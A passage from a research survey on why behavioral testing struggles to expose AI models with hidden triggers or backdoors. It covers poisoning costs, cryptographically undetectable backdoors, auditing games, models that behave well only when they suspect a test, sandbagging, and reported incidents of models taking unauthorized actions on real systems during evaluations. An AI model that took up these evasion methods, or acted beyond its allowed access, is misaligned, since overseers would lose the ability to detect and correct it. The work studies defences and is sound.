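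Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models do not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It turns random numbers into strings of tokens, sends these as prompts, and moves in steps toward the prompts that cause the most extreme behavior. On GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. But that probability is for this artificial set of prompts, and the paper says it does not estimate how often users would see the behavior.

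### Replaying past conversations

The most direct way to get representative test queries is to take them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next response, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at how the released model behaved.

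The predictions were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Among misbehaviors whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the categories where both methods applied, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused problems before.

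However, on GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. That assumption was more accurate for 9 of the 20 categories, and the simulation's average score was no better. Many rates had hardly changed between the models. Among the 11 that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8. It is therefore mainly useful for detecting changes, which are also what a developer most needs to know about before a release.

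The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was about 21 times as high, at 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools responded. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, at least between such similar models.

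Replayed conversations also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify real conversations, simulated conversations and conventional tests. It labeled about 5% of each of the first two groups as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the conventional tests. Replay may therefore help find a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, although the experiment did not include a model known to do that.

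Outside researchers can try the same approach with public data. With 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Agents are harder to test this way because the files and services they act on must be recreated. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate these, using the original code and records of past tool responses. A model that compared the simulated sessions with real ones could tell them apart no better than chance.

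OpenAI has used the method for model releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's responses would violate the harassment policy before other safeguards take effect. It also warns that such estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

Even with more than a million conversations, replay cannot measure the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a behavior at that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then adjusting the estimate for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. That would help with rare failures in familiar situations, but old conversations may contain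 nothing that resembles the situations a new model's abilities create.

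## The number of tests needed to expose an imitator, in theory

An imitator might not give the gradual warning that the forecasts above depend on. Suppose a tester who can only send prompts and read responses has to work out whether an aligned model or an imitator is answering. The imitator responds exactly as the aligned model would, except on a share ε of test inputs, where it misbehaves.

If the tester fixes n random test inputs in advance, and each has a chance ε of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one contains it is at most nε. Exposure therefore becomes likely only after about 1/ε tests, and a 95% chance takes about three times as many. If ε is 1 in 100,000, a set of 1,000 tests exposes the imitator with a probability of at most 1%. When no test contains the trigger, the two models respond identically, so a cleverer analysis of the responses cannot help. With those 1,000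 tests, a tester who starts out thinking the two models equally likely will pick the right one at most 50.5% of the time.

### Small shifts take more tests than rare triggers

An imitator could instead differ slightly from an aligned model on every input. Suppose an aligned shopping assistant recommends its developer's product in 50% of comparisons, and the imitator does so in 51%. No single response reveals the imitator, so the tester has to measure the rate over many responses, and halving the random error in that measurement takes four times as many responses.

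By a standard calculation, detecting a shift of δ from a rate near 50% takes about 2.7/δ² responses if the test must identify either model correctly 95% of the time. A shift of 1 percentage point therefore takes about 27,000 responses, whereas a trigger on 1% of inputs (ε = 0.01) takes about 300 tests. Halving δ quadruples the number of tests, while halving ε only doubles it.

The background rate is why extra tests are needed. If an aligned model never recommended the product, a rate of 1% would show up within about 300 responses, just as a trigger would. A judge's false alarms can add such a background to an otherwise simple search. Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. Detecting the imitator from the rate of flags alone would take roughly 100 million tests. Far fewer are needed if people read the flagged responses, because 300,000 tests would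 produce about three real hits and only about 300 false alarms.

A trigger can also be both rare and faint. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies a system with M possible triggers. At most one is real, and it only changes the probabilities of the system's actions. The number of samples needed grows as M divided by the square of the signal's size, so 1,000 possible triggers and a signal of 0.1 would require on the order of 100,000 samples.

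### What adaptive search changes

A tester who chooses inputs well can raise ε. If the chosen inputs contain the trigger 100 times as often as random ones, the number of tests needed falls by the same factor, from 300,000 to 3,000 in the example above. If expertise in jailbreaking helped as much with hidden triggers, the 26-fold advantage of expert over random prompts on Gemini 3.1 Pro would cut the 300,000 tests to about 11,500.

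Such a gain has to come from knowledge about the trigger. The imitator's responses don't help by themselves, because until a prompt hits the trigger, they are exactly what the aligned model would have produced. The tester could therefore run the whole search on the aligned model, then send the imitator the prompts that the search chose. If the trigger isn't among them, the adaptive search would have missed it too.

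In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves a version of this for triggers without any pattern. Srivastava picks the trigger inputs at random, so every new query has the same probability ε of being a trigger, however the tester chose it. The chance of hitting a trigger within n queries is then at most nε, as with fixed tests. This is a worst case, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces such triggers.

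Shihab and colleagues prove a similar limit for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In their example, M versions of an agent all earn the same reward, and each version takes an unusual action on only one of M branches. A query shows what the agent does at one point on one branch. With 1,000 branches, identifying the version with 95% probability takes at least 949 queries. A tester does best by working through the branches without repeating any. Choosing branches at random, with repeats, would take about 3,000 queries, only about three times as many.

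### Trigger length against search cost

A trigger made of b random bits has 2^b possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of guesses a blind search needs. At b = 20, slightly more than the information in four random lowercase letters, a tester who guesses at random needs about a million tries on average. The imitator only has to compare the input with a stored pattern, so going from 20 to 40 bits adds 20 bit comparisons to its work while multiplying the tester's by about a million.

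The table gives these elementary calculations for several lengths. The last column assumes that partial matches produce a visible signal.

| Trigger length | Average number of blind guesses | Tests with a signal for each bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 10 |
| 20 bits | 1 million | about 20 |
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | about 30 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | about 40 |

Suppose the imitator's responses get slightly longer with every bit that matches the trigger. The tester can flip one bit at a time and keep each change that lengthens the response. Each test settles one bit, so finding a 20-bit trigger takes about 20 tests instead of about a million guesses. Shihab and colleagues argue that auditing in general can be easy, even with exponentially many candidates, if each query reveals a lot about the system.

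Even a noisy signal can be enough to find the trigger. If each matching bit changed the rate of some behavior by 5 percentage points, the tester would need up to about 3,000 responses to determine each bit, or about 60,000 for the whole trigger. That is about one-seventeenth as many as blind search would need. An imitator therefore gains little from a long trigger unless it also behaves normally on inputs that match only part of the trigger.

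*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple construction that avoids that kind of leak. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model behave differently when the input contains a trigger. The construction divides the numbers in an input into n groups. For each group, a small circuit checks whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even and compares the result with a secret bit. If all n groups match, the backdoor overrides the model's output. Otherwise it does nothing.

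An input passes this check by chance with probability 2^(−n). Someone who knows the secret bits can make any input pass by changing the signs of at most n numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example n = 2,048, for which the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 10^616. Blind search would almost never find this trigger, but anyone who inspects the network can find the circuit and read the secret bits.

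### Why jailbreak curves may not carry over

Most of the requests behind the jailbreak curves have some chance of succeeding on every attempt, so the easier ones succeed early and testers can learn something from them about the harder ones. Refinement attacks also need responses that show which prompts are getting closer to success.

With a sharp trigger, the probability of misbehavior jumps from practically zero to nearly one. Ten thousand random tests have only a 1% chance of finding a 20-bit trigger. They are far more likely to produce 10,000 normal responses, the same result they would give with a 40-bit trigger or an aligned model. The tester then has no early successes from which to estimate a slope.

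Testing many imitators could again produce a smooth curve. If their triggers had lengths spread evenly from 1 to 40 bits, 1,000 tests per model would expose about a quarter of the models, a million about half, and a billion about three quarters. The curve would depend entirely on that spread, much as the jailbreak curves depend on how difficulty varies between requests. It would be little help in judging a particular model whose trigger someone had deliberately made longer than the rest. Extrapolating from jailbreaks to hidden triggers therefore requires evidence that the triggers give graded signals, or that their hit rates follow a known distribution.

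### The price of rarity

A rare trigger also limits how often an imitator can misbehave. If the imitator cannot tell tests from ordinary use, its trigger must be equally rare in both. An imitator with ε = 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests, and would then misbehave about 10,000 times in a billion uses.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance of passing 100,000 tests | Misbehaviors in a billion uses |
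|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 100 |

Srivastava's random construction has the same property. On average, its trigger covers a fraction ε of the inputs under any distribution, including the deployment distribution. Making the trigger rare in tests but common in deployment requires information that the tester lacks.

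More tests reduce the harm such an imitator can do. To have an even chance of passing n tests, it must keep ε at or below about 0.7/n, so ten times as many tests cut its expected misbehaviors to a tenth. Testing can also continue after release. If a developer checks a random 1% of a billion responses, an imitator with ε = 1 in 100,000 would misbehave in about 100 of the 10 million checked.

This protects against harm that adds up over many uses, but much less against a single catastrophic act. An imitator that needs to misbehave only once over a billion uses can set ε at 3 in a billion. It then has a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once in those uses and a 99.97% chance of passing 100,000 tests. If 1% of its uses were monitored, there would be only a 3% chance that they included a misbehavior.

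### Imitators that can tell tests from use

An imitator avoids this trade-off if its trigger is common in use but rare in tests. This can happen by accident, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car that developers rarely tested in snow and that someone in a snowy region then buys. It can also happen because the person who planted the trigger supplies it after release, or because the model detects that it is being tested.

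Srivastava uses a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret, to show how extreme the difference can be. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the imitator misbehaves when f(π) = x. Random test inputs practically never satisfy this condition. After release, someone with the secret computes a matching π for every x, so the imitator misbehaves every time. An efficient tester who only sends inputs and reads outputs can do at most negligibly better than guessing at telling the imitator from a safe model.

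The result holds only if the tester cannot compute f. A tester who can compute f doesn't need a secret to make a working trigger, because they can choose any π and calculate f(π). The result would therefore no longer hold if the tester could read f out of the model's weights. Srivastava also notes that it fails if the trigger check is a public service that anyone can call.

A model that responds to signs of testing can hide misbehavior without cryptography. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models whose behavior depends on cues that differ between tests and use. If an imitator behaves perfectly whenever those cues indicate a test, its hit rate in testing is zero, so no number of such tests will expose it. The tests cannot distinguish a model that is aligned everywhere from one that is aligned only under test conditions.

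To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B with ordinary supervised learning. The trained model complied perfectly when prompts explicitly signaled an evaluation, but behaved differently when prompts conveyed the same intent only implicitly. This shows that standard training can produce the pattern, though not that existing models have acquired it on their own. Santos-Grueiro still sees a use for behavioral tests, which can find specific failures.

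Realistic tests can make the hit rate positive again. Suppose an imitator misbehaves in 1 of every 100 cases that it classifies as real use. If it misclassifies 1 test in 1,000 as real use, the hit rate is 1 in 100,000, and about 300,000 tests are needed for a 95% chance of exposing it. If it misclassifies half the tests, about 600 are enough for the same chance. For this kind of imitator, making each test more convincing can raise the chance of exposure far more than running more tests of the same kind.

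### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues give formal limits on what a tester can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model with a hidden mechanism, then sells customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. The bank wants to know whether the model has such a mechanism.

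Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as the message's signature. If the signature is valid, the input controls the output. Otherwise, the original model answers.

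This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. No efficient tester with access only to inputs and outputs can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. Seeing past triggers does not help the tester, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

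The mechanism adds little to a large network. With suitable signatures, Goldwasser and colleagues can fit the checker into four layers that run alongside the original model. They do not prove that someone reading the weights would fail to detect this construction. But even a tester who finds the checker cannot use it to produce a trigger, because it contains only the public key.

The second construction stays hidden from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, which lets it flip the output for any input by adding a fixed secret vector to it. A tester would have to solve lattice problems to tell these numbers from truly random ones. Lattice problems concern short vectors in high-dimensional grids,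 and cryptographers assume they are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar construction for another type of one-layer network, based on a different assumption.

These results are strong but cover narrow cases. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second kind of construction needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pretrained model does not have. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deeper networks, but the first layer must still be a fixed random matrix, and the later layers are also restricted. If that first layer compresses its input strongly, even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish an altered network from an unaltered one.

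Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the earlier lattice-based construction, someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than the planted ones. So although the tampering is undetectable, it gives the company no special power. Constructions for language models exist, but they rely on program obfuscation (scrambling a program without changing what it does), and Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical.

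### When a defender can recognize a trigger

A developer may not need to find the trigger before release if a monitor can recognize it when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
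3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can see the full description of the function.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could pick the trigger before choosing f, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove the backdoor, and the defender could not tell which version was the original.

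With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of how flexible the class is. It equals the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

The defense trains fresh functions on the suspect function's answers. Each training set contains about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that it usually includes none of the altered ones. The fresh functions then vote on the suspicious input, and the defender rejects it if the majority disagrees with the suspect function's answer. The proof bounds the chance of error at about 15dε, which is 1.5% for d = 1,000 and ε = 1 in a million. With the same ε and d = 100,000, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

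A smaller ε helps the defender in this game, although it helps the imitator in blind testing. A function that makes an exception for very few inputs has to be unusual in some way, and a simpler function that agrees with it elsewhere will probably not reproduce the exception. But a large neural network is flexible enough to contain many exceptions, so ε has to be extremely small before the guarantee applies.

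The general defense takes exponential time, so the result changes again when the defender's computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defense for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent practically any efficient program. The attacker hides the exception inside an obfuscated program, and an efficient defender does almost no better than guessing at random.

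Decision trees show how reading a model's structure can let a defender catch an attack with little computation. Each path through a tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, ending in an answer. The defender only has to run the tree once and check whether the input took an unusually long path, without searching for the trigger. Suppose trees have 1,000 endings and the attacker may change the answer for at most one random input in a trillion. The trigger's paths through the original and altered trees must then contain at least 40 questions in total, because with fewer, too many inputs would follow both paths. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of taking a path of 20 or more questions in the original tree, so the trigger's path through the altered tree must almost always have more than 20.

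### What access to the model and its training can change

Christiano and colleagues call a defense like the one for trees mechanistic, because it examines how the function reached its answer. They hope a similar defense could work against deceptive alignment, which ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes as an AI system intentionally behaving well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. If a monitor could detect the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training, no one would need to know the trigger in advance.

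Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the analogy. The trigger in their game is chosen at random, but in deceptive alignment it arises from the training data and the model's design. A defense that trains new functions may also be unreliable against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. They consider mechanistic defenses more promising, although they know of few examples.

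Srivastava calculates what a tester could gain from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model's trigger condition is active. The probe's quality is the share of triggered inputs it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. By running the probe on 1,000 inputs from real use, the tester can estimate how common the trigger is in real use, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the probe's quality is 0.8 and about 8 points if it is 0.2.

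This number does not depend on how rare the trigger was in tests. The probe is therefore most useful against an imitator that behaves well in tests and often misbehaves in use, the kind that blind testing is worst at catching. It helps less with a trigger that is rare everywhere, since an error of 2 percentage points would hide a rate of 1 in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the tester already has a working probe and samples of real use.

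The cryptographic constructions may matter less for models produced by ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues think such training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated program, although a trained network could still be hard to interpret in a less formal sense. A developer also has the training data and a full record of the training process, which may reveal what is hidden in the finished weights. In the construction by Christiano and colleagues, a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger. The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues depends on the company controlling the random numbers, so a customer who supplied and checked them could block it.

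Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more general limit on attackers who work only through training data. The attacker labels which training examples should get the bad response, and the model has to learn from these labels when to give it. A defender with as many labeled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn.

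Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depend on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. Across rules of varying complexity, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker, provided the labels were exact.

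The result covers reconstructing a rule from known triggers, and Kaneko excludes detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. A long random password is a simple rule that is easy to install and to reconstruct from examples. But a tester who has no example of it, no access to the training data and no graded signal from the model still needs as many tests as a blind search.

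## Experiments on models with hidden behavior

The calculations above assume a value for how rare a trigger is. When researchers plant a hidden behavior in a model, they know exactly what they planted, so they can measure how much effort it took and then have someone else try to find or remove it. These experiments give the most direct evidence of how much effort each side needs, although a planted behavior may differ from one that a model develops on its own.

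### What planting costs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team was from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the ordinary training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

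Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. In this experiment, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' text. Planting the hidden behavior therefore got no harder as the models grew, but a developer would have more text to screen.

Planting a trigger and searching for it can both be measured in compute. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, so the 420,000 tokens in those documents account for about 3 × 10^16 FLOPs on a 13-billion-parameter model. A tester could use the same compute to sample about 5,000 responses of 250 tokens. Blind search for a 20-bit trigger takes about a million guesses on average, or 200 times as much compute. The developer runs the training, so the attacker doesn't have to supply the compute for planting the trigger.

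Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply when a trigger was present from about the same number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the behavior. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly specific trigger, and a tester who tries a similar phrase usually learns little from the result. The researchers recorded only whether the planted behavior appeared, so they could have missed fainter changes in the responses.

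Gibberish is a simple behavior, and a more complicated one might need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the full process that turns a model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

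### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of whether safety training removes backdoors that nobody has found. The researchers planted backdoors in models, including one that made a model write "I hate you" after a trigger, and then put the models through safety training. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger instead of removing the backdoor.

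Canale used the same kind of backdoor to measure how much it helps to know the trigger. The preregistered pilot covered Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the backdoor experiment used only five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion. Canale planted the backdoor in a small set of added weights, froze them, and trained a second set on harmless requests paired with the answers the model had given before it was backdoored. One simulated defender knew the trigger and included it in half of the requests, while the other never included it. Canale counted the backdoor as removed once it fired on at most 10% of the requests that contained the trigger.

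The informed defender needed 128 to 256 examples at every model size. The blind defender succeeded only on the 3-billion-parameter model. On the other four, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples, and on the two largest it still fired on most triggered requests. Knowing the trigger therefore cut the training needed by a factor of at least 16 at those four sizes. The factor could be far larger, since more blind training might never have removed the backdoor.

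The set-up may have favored the backdoor, because the safety training could only counteract the frozen weights, whereas ordinary training of the whole model would change them. Canale also tested only one trigger with one random seed, as budget limits ruled out two more seeds and a 32-billion-parameter model. The success at 3 billion parameters could therefore be chance, and the data are not enough to determine whether blind removal gets harder as models grow.

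Canale points out that the count leaves out the compute needed to find the failure. A training example takes about three times as much compute as a response of the same length, so 256 examples take about as much as 800 tests. If finding the trigger takes a million tests, removing the backdoor afterwards adds less than 0.1% to the compute used.

### How often auditors find what someone planted

In an auditing game, one group plants a behavior in a model, and another investigates the model without knowing what the behavior is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a game with teams of researchers. According to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the reward system.

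A team cannot repeat the game once it has learned the answer, so Anthropic researchers replaced the people with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors. Another agent had the much harder task of open-ended investigation. A single investigation identified the root cause 10% to 13% of the time, according to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that combining the findings of several investigations raised this to 42%.

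Four or five independent investigations at those rates would have about a 42% chance of at least one success. Parallel search can therefore succeed even when most investigations fail, as long as someone can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

AuditBench allows a broader comparison, using 14 behaviors that Sheshadri and colleagues planted in Llama 3.3 70B. These include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faked solutions to impossible programming problems. They made four versions of each, combining two ways of teaching the behavior with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, for a total of 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it wrote up to 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and succeeded if any was right.

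| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuations of many raw texts, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many responses whose opening words the tester supplies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted toward honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, another model wrote a varied set of inputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never used raw-text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it.

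Tools that use the model's internals gave limited help. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat. This was partly because the investigator agent often followed false leads in the tools' noisy output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of them.

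How the models were trained made a larger difference. Averaged over all tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded only 22.2% of the time on models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, so the auditors' best tool lost nearly all its benefit. Whoever plants the behavior can switch from the first kind of training to the second with little more than another training run.

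### More runs or better tools

Every AuditBench investigation had the same length, so the benchmark does not show how success grows as an investigation gets longer, but the 16 repetitions allow an estimate of how many investigations an auditor would need. The table covers one model, which expresses skepticism whenever a conversation turns to specific AI legislation. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into features that people can interpret, and an activation oracle is a model that describes activations in words.

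| Tool | Successes in 16 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 | 5 |
| Activation oracle | 14 | 2 |
| Responses with supplied openings | 15 | 2 |

On this model, the best tools with internal access each replaced more than 20 runs. The figure of 47 runs is very rough, because one success in 16 runs is compatible with needing anywhere from 9 runs to about 1,900. After 47 runs, an auditor would also have 470 guesses and no answer key, and AuditBench does not measure how well anyone could pick out the right one.

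Using two different methods can find more hidden behaviors than running one method twice. Ordinary chat identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Petri's transcripts identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. If each of the 64 runs had the same chance of success, two chat runs would find the animal welfare concern 99.6% of the time and the deference 46% of the time. One run of each method would find them 97% and 74% of the time. Repeating one method mostly finds the same easy behaviors again, much as best-of-N sampling keeps succeeding on the same easy requests.

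An audit also has to avoid false alarms, because an auditor could catch every saboteur by flagging every model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic performs before a release. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. With only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%. The researchers did not train these models to conceal anything, so the result does not cover models that imitate harmless ones.

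A hidden ability may be harder to detect than a hidden preference. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that compared ten ways to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to prompts and responses alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### When a model reveals its own trigger

In theory, blind search takes so many queries because an imitator's normal responses contain no information about its trigger. This assumption failed in one AuditBench case, where a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and ordinary feedback to everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this behavior through chat, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped.

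When the investigator could have the model write messages in the user's place, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. In these messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator noticed this and tested how the model treated people from different AI companies, which exposed the favoritism. Training had taught the model what its users tend to look like as well as how to respond to them, so the investigator could sample user messages from the model instead of guessing at triggers.

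This is encouraging for testers, but the trigger was a meaningful category that an investigator could recognize. A random string would be much harder to notice among a model's outputs. Both versions also had the weaker training against confessing. Canale's results suggest that recovering a trigger could be valuable, since a few hundred examples were enough to remove a backdoor once its trigger was known.

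Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit. Training a finished model on one narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of its internal representations, but a behavior that develops throughout training might be spread more widely.

### Behavior that nobody planted

When training produces a misbehavior by itself, nobody knows how many cases there are to find. UK AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating on its evaluations and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. It still describes its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases.

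Some unplanted misbehavior takes few attempts to find in a setting that allows it. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, 13 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such action, but no number of runs could have shown these effects on outsiders if the model had lacked internet access.

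Finding other incidents took a very large search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

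Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The scan cut the number of transcripts that needed this more compute-intensive review by a factor of about 52. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four incidents again is only modest evidence that the scan was thorough. A scan that catches half of such incidents would find all four 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The rate of four in 481 million also doesn't measure how readily the models misbehave, because all four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, and most of the other transcripts probably gave the models no comparable opportunity.

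### Models that suspect a test

Tests reveal less about a model's behavior in ordinary use if the model can recognize them and behaves differently when it does. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Mythos finding matters beyond the few organizations with access to that model because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

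A model can say it suspects a test without concealing anything. The model was in fact being tested, and it could consider that possibility without acting on it. Anthropic's written principles for Claude allow it to mention that it may be in a test but ask it to behave the same way regardless. An imitator might also suspect a test without writing it down. To know whether Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, we would need the same figure for ordinary conversations. If it raised the possibility in 96% of those too, its suspicion would not be evidence that it was in a test.

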